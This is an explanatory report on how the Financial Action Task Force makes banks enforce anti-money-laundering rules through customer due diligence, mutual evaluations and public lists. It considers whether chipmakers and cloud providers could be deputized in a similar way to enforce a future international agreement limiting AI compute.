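# Making private firms enforce an international AI agreement: the Financial Action Task Force model

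## Making private firms enforce public rules: the idea and its origin in banking

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons proliferation. National laws that follow these standards require banks and certain other businesses to identify their customers, monitor their transactions, and report any that look criminal to the authorities. Some researchers and companies now propose similar duties for firms that sell or rent out the computing power behind advanced AI.

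Most of this work falls to people with no police powers. Suppose that a customer of a Belgian bank, who has told the bank that she works part-time in a shop, deposits several thousand euros in cash for the third time in a month. The police won't learn of the deposit unless the bank reports it, so the clerk has to ask where the money came from. According to *Banks*, a brochure from the Belgian banking federation Febelfin, a bank that finds signs of higher risk must obtain further information, monitor the customer's transactions more closely and update its data on her faster. If it suspects laundering, it must report to CFI, the Belgian agency that receives such reports, and if necessary end the relationship. She may have sold a car, but the bank doesn't have to establish that before reporting, because the duty to report requires only suspicion.

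### What deputization is

The clerk's position is an example of deputization, in which the law requires private firms to detect, report or block violations by their own customers. Several other arrangements look similar but work differently.

Voluntary self-regulation imposes no legal duty on firms. By 2023 seven leading US AI companies had agreed to a set of safety and security standards, but Egan and Heim (2023) observed in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that nobody could enforce the standards and that they were unlikely to change how the rest of the industry behaved. Licensing has legal force, but it concerns the fitness of the firm that holds the license. A state can license banks strictly without requiring them to check their depositors, though in practice states often make such checks a condition of the license.

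Ordinary liability for one's own acts is easier to confuse with deputization, since both can lead to a large fine. Huang's University of Chicago dissertation on gatekeepers compares some useful cases. The French cement company Lafarge pleaded guilty in 2022 to a crime of its own, conspiring to provide material support to terrorist organizations, including ISIS, at a cost of $780 million. HSBC, a London bank, received an $85 million fine for failing to monitor its customers adequately for money laundering and terrorist financing, whether or not it had helped any of them. In 2023 the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Google was not liable for aiding terrorism through its users' activity on YouTube, and Google was left with no monitoring duty like HSBC's. Deputization exists where a law creates it, so one firm that profits from strangers' conduct may be deputized while another is not.

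Screening against a sanctions list requires a bank only to compare names, because the government has already decided who the forbidden parties are. Fuller deputization requires the bank to form its own suspicions about people who are on no list, which is much harder. Bosma, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose conclusions appear in India Education Diary's *University of Amsterdam*, found that banks can manage the lists and customer records but have more difficulty spotting payments connected with terrorism, because the sums are often small and may come from wages or benefits.

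### Kraakman's four conditions

The case for holding one party liable for another's wrong usually starts with *Gatekeepers*, an article by the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman. Kraakman (1986) used the term gatekeeper liability for liability on private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers," such as the accountants and lawyers whose services a fraudulent company needs. The economic argument, as Huang summarizes it, is that gatekeepers make deterrence cheaper. Heavier penalties do not deter an offender who has no assets to lose, so the state has to catch more offenders, which is expensive. A firm that already deals with the offender may notice the misconduct sooner and at lower cost.

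That argument holds only under certain conditions. Kraakman gave four, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) reproduces them and applies them to the internet.

1. *There is serious misconduct that practicable penalties cannot deter.* Hu (2021), in *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse*, gives the typical reasons: the authorities cannot identify or find the offender, or the offender has too little property to fear a judgment. Hu adds a difficulty that Kraakman did not discuss, the offender who lives abroad, where prosecutors depend on another state's help. A drug trafficker with accounts in several countries meets this condition easily. An established public company mostly does not, since it is easy to find and has a reputation to protect.

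2. *Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.* A bank that lends to a fraudster loses its own money, so it checks borrowers without any law telling it to. A launderer's deposit brings the bank fees while the harm falls on other people, and there the law has to supply the motive.

3. *Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.* One strict bank in a town of lax ones only sends the launderer across the street. Zittrain's history has a sharper example. Grokster, a company that distributed file-sharing software, lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, and the loss had no practical impact on the spread of such software. The newer systems often had no central website or service left for anyone to shut down.

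4. *Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.* A publisher who already edits every page can look for libel at little extra expense. The operator of an online bulletin board would have to read everything that strangers post and judge whether it is true, which Zittrain calls "no easy task."

Kraakman also counted the burden that gatekeeping puts on innocent third parties by adding friction to their dealings with the firm. The shop worker who sold her car bears some of that burden.

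Banks' incentives fit the list less neatly than one might expect. Drawing on newly released archival records, Gadinis and Mangels argue in *Collaborative Gatekeepers* that private industry embraced the proposals for wider anti-laundering duties instead of fighting them. This seems inconsistent with the picture of a bank that would rather take the fees. A bank may be willing to turn dirty money away if its rivals must do so too, but lack an incentive to act alone.

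Gadinis reports that J.P. Morgan hired 8,000 people in 2014 alone to improve its compliance with anti-laundering law, after a $2.6 billion penalty for failing to spot Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme. Legal rules can therefore make firms put more effort into compliance. Whether the cost is reasonable depends on how much crime those 8,000 people catch, which the hiring figure doesn't measure.

The duty to report creates a deeper mismatch. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who refuse to deal with people they take to be bad, and chaperones, who know a client well enough to monitor and influence the client's conduct over time. The Belgian bank has to do some of each. But Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, a response to Gadinis and Mangels, pointed out that under their reporting model a gatekeeper satisfies its duty by passing on its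 suspicion and need do nothing more to disrupt the wrong, which falls well short of withholding cooperation. A report prevents a crime only if an official reads it and acts, so any test of reliable prevention has to cover the agency that receives the report as well as the bank.

### Money laundering and the FATF system

Money laundering means making the proceeds of crime look as if they came from a lawful source. The standard description has three stages. In *placement*, the criminal gets the money into the financial system, for instance by paying cash into accounts in small amounts or mixing it with the takings of a restaurant. In *layering*, the criminal moves the money through transfers, companies and countries until the trail back to the crime is hard to follow. In *integration*, the money returns to the criminal in a respectable form, such as a house, a business or a loan from a company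 that the criminal secretly owns. Not every scheme goes through all three stages (an embezzler's money is in a bank from the start), but they show why governments turned to banks. Criminals who earn cash have to get it into the financial system somewhere, and later transfers usually need a bank to carry them out.

FATF grew out of concern about drug money in the 1980s. The organization's thirty-year history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), cites a United Nations estimate that drug trafficking brought in $300 billion worldwide in 1987, and puts the Medellín cartel's proceeds at $420 million a week. Many countries had no laws against money laundering, so authorities could lose track of the money as soon as it crossed a border. Leaders of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, created FATF at their Paris summit in July 1989. Its sixteen original members were the summit participants,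 including the European Commission, and eight other countries, among them the banking centers of Switzerland and Luxembourg.

Within a year FATF had agreed on its 40 Recommendations, and in 1991 it began to monitor whether its members were carrying them out. As the legal summary *FATF Recommendations* outlines them, they cover

- the criminal laws a country needs against illicit finance,
- the authorities it needs for financial supervision and law enforcement,
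- the duties of financial institutions to identify customers, keep records and report,
- cooperation with other countries in criminal and civil cases.

In 1996, according to CTIF-CFI's *FATF*, a page by the Belgian agency from the opening example, FATF extended its scope from drug money to the proceeds of all serious crimes underlying laundering. It added terrorist financing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012, with Iran and North Korea in mind. According to FATF's history, the 2001 attackers spent about $500,000 on planning, far less than the cartel took in each week, and money meant for terrorism need not come from crime. Governments had designed the system to find large amounts of dirty money, and they now also wanted it to find small amounts of clean money. Kraakman's first condition was, if anything, easier to meet for terrorism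 than for drugs, but the one about detection at reasonable cost became much harder to meet.

FATF was formally a temporary body until April 2019, when ministers gave it an open-ended mandate. It now lists 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, which has been suspended since February 2023. The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council are also members, bringing the total to the 40 given in the Austrian Ministry of Finance's *Financial Action Task Force*. Most countries take part through nine regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering and the Council of Europe's committee MONEYVAL. In 2019 FATF counted 205 countries in the whole network.

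The system works on three levels. The bottom level consists of obliged entities, the firms with legal duties to help prevent money laundering. These include banks and the other trades that FATF designates, which Tilahun lists in *Legal Professionals as Gatekeepers*as casinos, real estate agents, dealers in precious metals and stones, firms that set up trusts and companies, lawyers, notaries and accountants. Tilahun divides their duties into relatively passive ones, checking customers, and active ones, cooperating with the state. National authorities form the middle level. Supervisors check that firms do what the law requires, while a financial intelligence unit, such as Belgium's CFI, receives the firms' reports, analyzes them and passes them on. At the top level, states assess one another in reviews called mutual evaluations, and FATF publicly lists states that fall short.

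### From bank accounts to computing power

Training an advanced AI model takes a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialized chips supply. Egan and Heim propose that US cloud companies identify their largest AI customers much as banks identify depositors. They explain why the need for compute might give governments a point of control. The compute used in training had grown by a factor of 55 million between 2010 and the time of their paper, and most developers could not practically build their own data centers, so they rented from compute providers, most of them American. A provider bills by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations, so it already has the figure a regulator would want. It can also cut off a customer at any moment, whereas an exporter cannot recall a chip that has left the country.

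In Kraakman's terms, these are claims about low-cost detection and reliable prevention, and they are plausible for rented compute. They apply less well to a company that trains models on its own machines. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies might also have to monitor themselves and keep records. That could be sensible regulation, but it would not be deputization, because there is no customer and the company doing the monitoring would be the same one that might break the rule.

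Their proposal is also for one country's law. In this report, an international AI agreement means a binding agreement among states to limit AI. It might cap the size of training runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It might also limit how many advanced chips a country or company may hold, or deny chips and cloud access to barred parties. Different firms could notice each kind of breach. A cloud company can see how much compute a customer uses, a chipmaker knows how many chips it has sold and to whom, and a data center operator knows what equipment it houses.

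No binding agreement of this kind appears to exist as of December 2026. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, a treaty that opened for signature in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit compute. The closest existing limits are national, such as the export controls on advanced AI chips that the United States introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. FATF had an easier start because some countries already had laws against money laundering in 1989, and the founding governments agreed that they wanted to tackle drug money. States have yet to agree on which AI development, if any, to forbid.

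If governments did agree on limits, could they rely on chipmakers, cloud companies and data centers to enforce them, as they rely on banks to enforce the laws against money laundering? And would the violations caught justify the burden on the firms and their innocent customers?

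## How FATF standards that bind no one become duties of banks

There is no FATF treaty, so a country that does not require its banks to identify their customers breaks no agreement with FATF. The body was set up by a summit declaration and operates under a mandate that, by its own terms, creates no legal rights or obligations. FATF cannot fine a government, and no court hears complaints that a state has ignored a Recommendation. A bank that fails to identify its customers, however, breaks the law of the country where it operates.

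Lawyers call rules like these soft law, meaning that states expect one another to follow them although they have no legal force. Some of the 40 Recommendations repeat duties that are binding for other reasons. Recommendation 7, for instance, covers Security Council sanctions against the financing of weapons of mass destruction, which UN members have to carry out anyway. Customer checks have weaker support in treaties. The UN conventions against organized crime and corruption oblige their parties to make banks identify customers, but they leave nearly all the detail to governments, which have mostly taken it from FATF.

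One attraction of soft law is speed. The UN General Assembly adopted a treaty against the financing of terrorism in December 1999, but it did not enter into force until April 2002. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, FATF agreed on its own standards on terrorist financing in about seven weeks.

### Recommendation 10 on its way to the bank counter

Recommendation 10 covers customer due diligence. *Financial Action Task Force Immediate Outcomes explained*, a guide from the Isle of Man's gambling regulator (GSC), summarizes it as verifying who customers are and understanding their business well enough to notice suspicious activity. FATF wrote the full text for governments rather than banks. Each government should put the principle of due diligence in law, but can decide how to impose the specific duties.

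Suppose a small import company asks a bank in Ghent for an account. Under Recommendation 10, the bank should identify the company's beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. FATF's explanatory note sets no fixed ownership threshold but gives 25% as an example.

EU law has made the example a binding rule. Belgium's current version is in a law it passed in 2017 to carry out an EU directive. Each member state wrote its own law, and these laws differed, so in 2024 the EU adopted a regulation that applies directly to firms in the same words everywhere. The regulation is the core of what officials call the single rulebook. It applies from July 10, 2027, though professional football clubs and football agents have until 2029. From July 2027, the Ghent bank will have to identify everyone who owns 25% or more of the import company, directly or through other companies, and anyone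 who controls it in some other way.

In places the regulation is stricter than FATF's standards. Recommendation 10 sets a threshold of €15,000 for checks on one-off transactions, and the regulation lowers it to €10,000. FATF asks banks to keep customer information up to date, but the regulation allows at most one year between updates for high-risk customers and five years for others.

The same package of laws created the Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) in Frankfurt, which began work in July 2025. For now, banks answer to national supervisors. In 2027, AMLA is due to select about 40 high-risk financial firms that operate in several member states, which it is due to supervise directly from 2028. National supervisors will continue to supervise the rest, under AMLA's coordination.

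If the import company banked in New York, the duty would come from a regulation by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury agency that serves as the US financial intelligence unit. The bank would look for owners at the same 25% threshold. It would also have to name one person who runs the company, such as the chief executive, however many owners it found. The US rule sets no fixed timetable for updating the file. The wider rules on banks' compliance programs may soon change. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes proposals by FinCEN and the banking agencies that would have banks concentrate on higher-risk customers and supervisors on "significant or systemic" failures.

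Both legal systems require written procedures, so the last step is the bank's own manual, which a clerk can follow without ever having heard of FATF. For the import company, the manual might require the clerk to get an extract from the companies register and a chart of the company's ownership. The clerk would then check the identity card of each owner above the threshold, ask what the account is for, and enter the answers into software that assigns a risk score. If the score is high, a cautious bank may also check owners with stakes below 25%. If the company refuses to name its owners, the bank will not open the account.

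If the clerk skips the question, the supervisor can fine the bank. If Belgium had left the question out of its law, the European Commission could have taken Belgium to the EU's court, because the directive made the recommendation binding on member states. Nobody could take the United States to court for the same omission. For states outside such a union, FATF relies on inspection by other governments.

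### How governments examine one another

In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries and international bodies rate a country on technical compliance and effectiveness. For technical compliance, they rate the country's laws and rules as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 Recommendations. For effectiveness, they rate the country as high, substantial, moderate or low on 11 results that FATF calls immediate outcomes. Isle of Man GSC explains that a low rating means the country achieves the outcome to a negligible extent or not at all.

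A country can have the laws FATF calls for and still get poor results from them. It complies with Recommendation 20 if its law requires banks to report suspicious transactions. It scores well on the sixth outcome only if its authorities also use those reports to detect and investigate crimes.

The evaluation of the United States shows the stages of a FATF review. The country under review first sends the assessors material on its laws, risks and record. The assessors then visit, which they did from March 9 to 27, 2026, and their report covers only the measures in place at that time. FATF's plenary, the meeting of all members, discussed and adopted the US report in October. Other countries could then raise problems with its quality or consistency before FATF published it on December 1. Assessors can also come from outside FATF. The International Monetary Fund led the evaluation of Austria that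 the plenary adopted in February, according to FATF (2026).

Every report contains a set of Key Recommended Actions. Countries with good ratings go into regular follow-up, while those with significant gaps go into enhanced follow-up and have to report back more intensively. In the round of evaluations that began in 2024, FATF cut the time for completing the actions from five years to three and shortened the whole cycle from about ten years to six. Countries that leave key deficiencies unresolved after three years may face public listing, as AMLP Forum's *FATF's fifth round procedures introduce a risk-based, time-sensitive evaluation cycle* points out.

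Worse ratings send a country straight to the International Co-operation Review Group, the committee that prepares FATF's public lists. Any one of these results is enough:

- partially compliant or non-compliant ratings on 15 or more of the 40 Recommendations (the previous round required 20);
- such ratings on three or more of six core Recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, terrorism sanctions, customer due diligence, record keeping and suspicious-activity reports;
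- low or moderate effectiveness on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low;
- low effectiveness on at least six outcomes.

A FATF delegation or regional body can also nominate a country it considers a threat to the financial system. The United States nominated Pakistan, which FATF put on the grey list in June 2018. FATF removed it in October 2022, after Pakistan had acted against terrorist financiers and passed reforms.

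A referred country normally gets a year to make progress before it can be listed, and the committee sets aside most countries with small financial sectors. The plenary then decides by consensus whether to list a country, so in practice three or four objecting members can stop a proposal.

### The grey list and the call-for-action list

FATF revises its two lists every February, June and October. The grey list, officially "Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring", contains countries that have promised to fix their deficiencies by agreed deadlines. On October 30, 2026, FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from it, according to the FinCEN notice in Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The U.S. Treasury reported that in June FATF had added Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina and removed Algeria and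 Namibia.

The call-for-action list, which journalists call the blacklist, is much shorter. In October 2026 it contained Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. For Myanmar, FATF asks states only for enhanced due diligence, a closer check on customers and transactions. For Iran and North Korea, it also asks for countermeasures, which restrict financial dealings with those countries.

In Britain these requests take effect almost automatically. British regulations define a "call for action country" as one on FATF's list, and HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) tells firms to consult the list on FATF's website. A British bank must therefore apply closer checks to a customer who lives in Myanmar, but need not do so for one who was only born there. When FATF adds a country to the list, British firms acquire new duties without a further vote in Parliament.

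FATF asks for nothing comparable for countries on the grey list. It says publicly that it does not call for enhanced due diligence on them, and it cautions against cutting off whole classes of customers. Governments still work hard to stay off the list.

### Why a list without sanctions still hurts

The best-known explanation is in the political scientist Julia Morse's book *The Bankers' Blacklist*, which calls the process unofficial market enforcement. A bank needs some measure of how risky a foreign country is, and FATF publishes one for free. Once Bosnia appears on the grey list, a compliance department in Vienna may raise the risk score of every payment from Sarajevo. Its staff ask more questions, and payments slow down. Some foreign banks may decide that such a small market doesn't justify the extra work, and investors may want a higher return. Bosnian banks then complain to their government,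 which gives it a reason to pass the laws that FATF wants. Morse found that listed states made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted states. Estimates of how much listing harms a country's economy vary.

Several governments have written FATF's lists into their rules for banks, so "unofficial" needs some qualification. Until June 30, 2026, British law required enhanced checks on customers from countries on either FATF's grey list or its call-for-action list. HM Treasury explains that the automatic requirement has since applied only to the call-for-action list. The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries and has largely followed FATF's choices. Its *Anti-money laundering and countering the financing of terrorism at international level* sets out the legal mandate for that list.

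US rules leave more to banks' judgment. When FATF changes its lists, FinCEN tells banks to consider the change. FinCEN's *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions* reminds banks of their duty to monitor correspondent accounts, through which foreign banks make payments in dollars, and to check them more closely where necessary.

So the bank in Vienna may be following its own judgment, following its regulator's, or guessing what the regulator will think later. Morse's account probably holds for all three, because in each case the pressure reaches Sarajevo through private banks and without a sanction from FATF. The bank's reason matters to anyone who wants to copy the system, because a list may have much less effect where no domestic regulator backs it. The British change could test how much the legal duty mattered. If British banks keep treating grey-listed customers as they did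 before June, their own caution explains more of the effect than the old duty did.

### The 2026 evaluation of the United States

A wealthy country with a capable government can still fail badly in one area. PYMNTS's *Global Watchdog FATF Presses US on Corporate Transparency Gaps* (2026) reported that FATF found vulnerabilities in company ownership and in the regulation of professions outside finance, in a US system it otherwise considered mature and highly capable. *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), a critical commentary by a writer on offshore finance, quotes the report and gives the ratings. The United States was rated high or substantial for effectiveness on nine of the 11 outcomes, and compliant or largely compliant with 30 of the 40 Recommendations. Its strengths included financial intelligence, bank supervision and the recovery of criminal assets.

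The other two outcomes received the lowest possible rating. One concerns the supervision of non-financial businesses and professions. US lawyers, accountants, real estate agents and firms that set up companies and trusts still have no comprehensive anti-money-laundering duties. In the previous US evaluation, FATF rated banks and these professions together, so good performance by banks could partly make up for the lack of regulation of lawyers. FATF now rates the professions separately.

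The other low rating was for ownership transparency, which FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) had also rated low. After the 2016 report, Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. One of the act's stated purposes was to bring the United States into line with international standards. Reporting began in January 2024. FATF responded that year by raising the US rating on Recommendation 24, which covers the ownership of companies, from non-compliant to largely compliant (*United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024).

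But in March 2025, after domestic companies had filed about 15 million reports, FinCEN exempted them by an interim rule. It made the exemption permanent on August 11, 2026. Foreign companies must still report their non-American owners, but they need not report US citizens who helped them register, according to *Treasury repeals ownership reporting rules for US companies* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The original rule would have covered some 32 million companies. FATF's assessors estimated that the narrower rule would cover 11,667 foreign companies a year, and said the US had not shown that this narrower scope was proportionate to the risks. The US rating on Recommendation 24 fell to partially compliant.

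After the repeal, a bank in New York still has to ask a company that opens an account who owns it, but the government no longer has a central register of domestic owners to search. According to Pycraft, the assessors accepted that US investigators can identify owners in complex cases. But they objected that information is scattered and often slow to reach the authorities, which makes it hard to look systematically for companies involved in fraud, drug trafficking or sanctions evasion. GAO, the US government's auditor, similarly warns in *Limited Corporate Transparency Opens the Door for Fraud & Other Crimes* that drug cartels and fraudsters may disguise who owns a company to help launder money.

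FinCEN has asked the National Archives for permission to dispose of reports that now-exempt companies had already filed. Many members of the public had asked it to delete their data for privacy and security, and FinCEN concluded that public trust was another reason to do so. Public comment closed on November 30, the day before FATF published its evaluation. Nearly two dozen states have sued over the repeal. According to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*, they argue that the administration has unlawfully undone an act of Congress on its own.

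### What FATF can do to a powerful member

For now, the United States goes into enhanced follow-up, with three years to complete a set of actions that includes ending the reporting exemption for US persons. It is not on the grey list, which is more serious. The headline of Haberler's *FATF, ABD'yi artırılmış izlemeye aldı; kurumsal şeffaflıkta eksiklikler sürüyor* (2026), an Anadolu Agency story, mistakenly said that FATF had placed the country under "increased monitoring", the official name of the grey list.

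The United States was also well below the overall thresholds for referral. It had two weak outcomes, when nine trigger a referral, and at most ten weak Recommendations, when the threshold is fifteen. Because the thresholds are set to catch broad failure, a country that does most things well can neglect one of them for decades. The Treasury even presented the result as good news, announcing in November, before the report was public, that FATF had recognized the effectiveness of the US system.

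Market pressure is also likely to be weak here. Banks lose little by slowing business with Bosnia, but a bank that avoids the United States gives up most of its dollar business. The remaining option is persuasion, which has worked before, since Congress cited international standards when it passed the ownership law. But an administration with other priorities then gutted the law by regulation in little more than a year.

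If the United States has not acted on its Key Recommended Actions by the three-year deadline, FATF could in principle write to its ministers, send a high-level mission, issue a public statement or start the process toward listing. Each step would require other governments to confront the United States over a matter on which several of them have weak records themselves, and because FATF decides by consensus, a few US allies could block a listing.

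FATF has taken strong action against a large member once, when it suspended Russia on February 24, 2023 (FATF, 2026). It did so because Russia had invaded Ukraine a year earlier, which FATF called contrary to its principles, rather than because Russia had failed an evaluation. Russia can no longer take part in FATF's decisions but must still meet its standards. Ukraine has repeatedly asked FATF to blacklist Russia, but the members have not agreed, so the world's banks have not received the signal that a listing would have given.

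### The charge of unequal treatment

Governments of poorer countries have long argued, with good reason, that FATF lists them while sparing richer states. FATF listed 65 jurisdictions between 2010 and 2020. None belonged to the G7, and only Argentina and Turkey belonged to the G20. Of the 65, 28 were in the bottom half of the world ranking by economic output. Officials in such countries have to pay for anti-laundering lawyers and investigators from budgets that also fund food programs and power grids, and they ask why none of the countries pressing them is on the list.

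This doesn't show that FATF's assessors are biased, since poor countries may have weaker systems, and Bulgaria and Monaco were also on the grey list until October 2026. The stronger complaint is that the thresholds depend on the number of weaknesses and ignore how much damage each can do. For example, the lack of an ownership register in the United States probably helps more criminals than a dozen deficiencies in a small island state.

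FATF's members considered changing this in a strategic review that began in 2019. Under one proposal, a single low effectiveness rating would have sent a country to the listing committee for review, and then to the grey list if it did not fix the problem within a year. The rule would at first have applied only to FATF's own members. The United States would have qualified for review in 2016 because of its rating on company ownership, and it would qualify again now. Britain and several regional bodies supported the proposal, but enough members objected to block it. Participants in the talks thought the objections were self-interested. Members also rejected a plan to add the two Recommendations on beneficial ownership to the core group that can trigger a referral.

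According to FATF (2022), its revised procedures aim to focus the lists on the countries that pose the greatest risk to the international financial system, and to offer more support to countries with little capacity. Under criteria FATF set out in October 2024, countries that meet the referral thresholds get priority for review if they are FATF members, have high incomes or hold more than $10 billion in financial assets, up from $5 billion. The least developed countries stay out of active review unless FATF finds that they pose a significant risk, and those that do enter it can have two years to improve instead of one.

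These reforms should spare some of the poorest states a listing, but they add no rule that would send a rich state to the committee for one grave failure. Giles Thomson described this gap when he led the British delegation to FATF. He said that FATF held countries with widespread weaknesses to account but put too little pressure on those with major problems in one or two areas. Thomson became FATF's president in July 2026, but his two-year term will end before the United States' 2029 deadline to complete its actions.

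## Customer due diligence and the risk-based approach

Customer due diligence, the subject of Recommendation 10, means identifying a customer, verifying their identity, learning the purpose of the relationship and monitoring it. Bankers often call the identification part know-your-customer (KYC). Banks and their supervisors disagree mostly about how much of this work a particular customer requires.

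### The steps, followed through one customer

Suppose a company in Houston called Calder Pumps reconditions irrigation pumps and sells them to farms in Jordan and Iraq. A businessman in Amman owns 70% of the company, and its manager, who lives in Houston, owns the rest. Calder asks a bank for an account.

The bank first identifies the company by collecting its name, address and tax number. It then verifies these details against a source the customer does not control, such as the state's company records.

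Next the bank looks for beneficial owners, and both of Calder's owners meet the 25% threshold. If it could find none, it would name the senior manager instead, under FATF's explanatory note. A US bank has to verify the identity of the man in Amman, but it may normally accept the company's word that he is an owner unless it has reason to doubt it. Checking his passport won't show whether he holds the shares for somebody else.

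The bank also asks what the account is for. Calder expects about $80,000 a month from buyers in Jordan and Iraq and will spend most of it on parts and wages in Texas. Under US rules, banks use such answers to build a risk profile of the customer, which they can compare with later payments.

That comparison is the monitoring step. If $400,000 arrives from an electronics trader in Hong Kong, the bank's software should raise an alert, and an employee will ask Calder for the invoice. A large buyer may have paid through an affiliate.

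Finally, the bank has to keep its information up to date. Until FinCEN lifted the requirement in February 2026, US banks had to collect the owners' details again whenever a company opened another account. On November 17, FinCEN proposed writing this change into its rules. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026) welcomes the change on the grounds that asking again annoyed customers and achieved little else. Other parts of the proposal are stricter. Banks would no longer be able to accept an individual taxpayer identification number from a beneficial owner in place of a Social Security number. FinCEN would also confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it.

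### Simplified, standard and enhanced checks

Where risk is lower, a bank may simplify the standard checks described above. It might verify a customer's identity after opening the account, update the customer's file less often, or infer the purpose of a basic savings account without asking. It may not use simplified checks once it suspects money laundering or terrorist financing.

A bank applies enhanced checks where risk is higher. It may ask how the owner made his money and why individual payments were made, monitor the account more closely and require a senior manager to approve the relationship. FATF requires enhanced checks for a few groups regardless of the bank's own assessment of their risk, including senior foreign officials and foreign banks that want correspondent accounts. For nearly everyone else, including Calder, the bank must choose the grade of checks itself.

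### Why FATF moved away from fixed rules

That choice follows the risk-based approach, the rule that the strictness of checks should match the level of risk. Under Recommendation 1, governments assess the risks their countries face and direct their efforts accordingly. They also require banks and other obliged entities to do the same with their own customers, products and locations.

A fixed rule, by contrast, requires no judgment about the customer. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, whatever the teller thinks of the person making them. But a drug dealer who knows the threshold can deposit $9,000 at a time. Congress made it a crime to split deposits to avoid the report, but a bank can spot the splitting only by judging the pattern of deposits. The government can lower the threshold instead, but this produces many more reports on innocent people. In September 2026, as Morrison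 Foerster reported, FinCEN renewed an order that requires money transfer and similar businesses near the southwest border to report cash transactions between $1,000 and $10,000. It also narrowed the area covered in Texas and New Mexico from whole counties to particular zip codes.

FATF's original 1990 Recommendations relied mainly on uniform duties. Its 2003 revision let banks vary the extent of their checks with the risk, and in 2012 FATF made the risk-based approach its first Recommendation. One reason was that banks that check pensioners as closely as arms dealers have less time for the riskier customers. Another was that uniform rules exclude people who cannot provide the required documents. In South Africa, a requirement to prove one's home address excluded many residents of informal settlements until the government relaxed it for basic accounts in 2004.

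### How two competent banks can disagree

Suppose a national bank and a community bank near the port of Houston both score Calder's risk by rating each factor from 1 (low risk) to 5 (high risk), and they agree on every rating. Payments from Iraq get a 5 because the country has been on the grey list since June 2026. Used pumps are ordinary goods, and Calder has shown both banks its workshop and invoices. The banks differ only in how much weight they give each factor.

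| Factor | Rating | Weight at the national bank | Weight at the community bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries the payments come from | 5 | 35% | 25% |
| Owner's country of residence | 4 | 30% | 15% |
| Ownership structure | 2 | 15% | 20% |
| Type of goods | 2 | 10% | 25% |
| How well the bank can see the business | 1 | 10% | 15% |
| **Weighted score** | | **3.55** | **2.90** |

If both banks treat a score of 3.5 or more as high risk, Calder gets enhanced checks at the national bank and standard checks at the community bank. Neither bank has made a mistake, because their customers differ. A foreign owner and payments from Iraq set Calder apart from most of the national bank's business customers. The community bank has dozens of exporters with foreign buyers, so it learns more about risk from what they sell.

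US policy allows for this difference. In its April proposal to rewrite the rules on banks' compliance programs, *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), FinCEN says a community bank may rely on direct knowledge of local businesses where a large bank would need a more formal method. FinCEN prescribes no scoring model for either. That seems sensible as long as Calder is obeying the law. But if Calder turns out to have been laundering money, an examiner will find in the community bank's file that the bank scored a customer paid from Iraq at 2.90.

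### The argument that ambiguity makes banks defensive

Critics of the risk-based approach have built an argument on that situation. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A bank must judge a customer's risk beforehand, without a clear standard.
2. Its supervisor judges the bank afterwards, and may by then know that the customer was a criminal.
3. The supervisor can punish the bank for having been too lenient, while being too strict costs the bank little.
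4. A prudent bank will therefore collect paper to protect itself, or refuse the customer.

Banks complain that the standard is unclear. When FinCEN asked in 2020 how to make compliance programs more effective, some of the 111 responses said that setting priorities was difficult when examiners' expectations were vague or inconsistent. The national priorities FinCEN published in 2021 describe some threats only in general terms, and FinCEN acknowledges that banks may not know which specific threats to look for. In response to a 2024 proposal, however, commenters objected that its requirements were too prescriptive, and some also wanted firmer definitions of "effective" and "risk-based". They wanted discretion and an assurance that they would not be faulted for using it, which is reasonable but hard to write into a rule.

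The claim about hindsight draws on a well-known bias, in which people who know how something turned out tend to overrate how predictable it was. Supervisors reply that they examine a bank's procedures and do not expect it to catch every criminal. There is some evidence that enforcement targets failures much more serious than one wrong score for an exporter. Subject to Inquiry's *Old Wine, New Bottles* (2026), a legal commentary, cites a 2014 statement by FinCEN's director that the agency brought civil cases over "pervasive and systemic, or egregious, failures". Morrison Foerster found that enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 concentrated on willful misconduct, especially by repeat offenders.

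But this reply covers only penalties, and banks hear from examiners far more often than they pay penalties. An examiner can issue a written criticism, called a matter requiring attention, that obliges the bank to spend money fixing the problem. The US Treasury Secretary has complained of a "zero-tolerance focus on process and documentation" in such supervision. If he is right, banks have a reason to check boxes even when no examiner knows of any crime, because an examiner can see at once that a document is missing. So routine file inspections may explain more of the box-checking, and hindsight less, than critics suppose.

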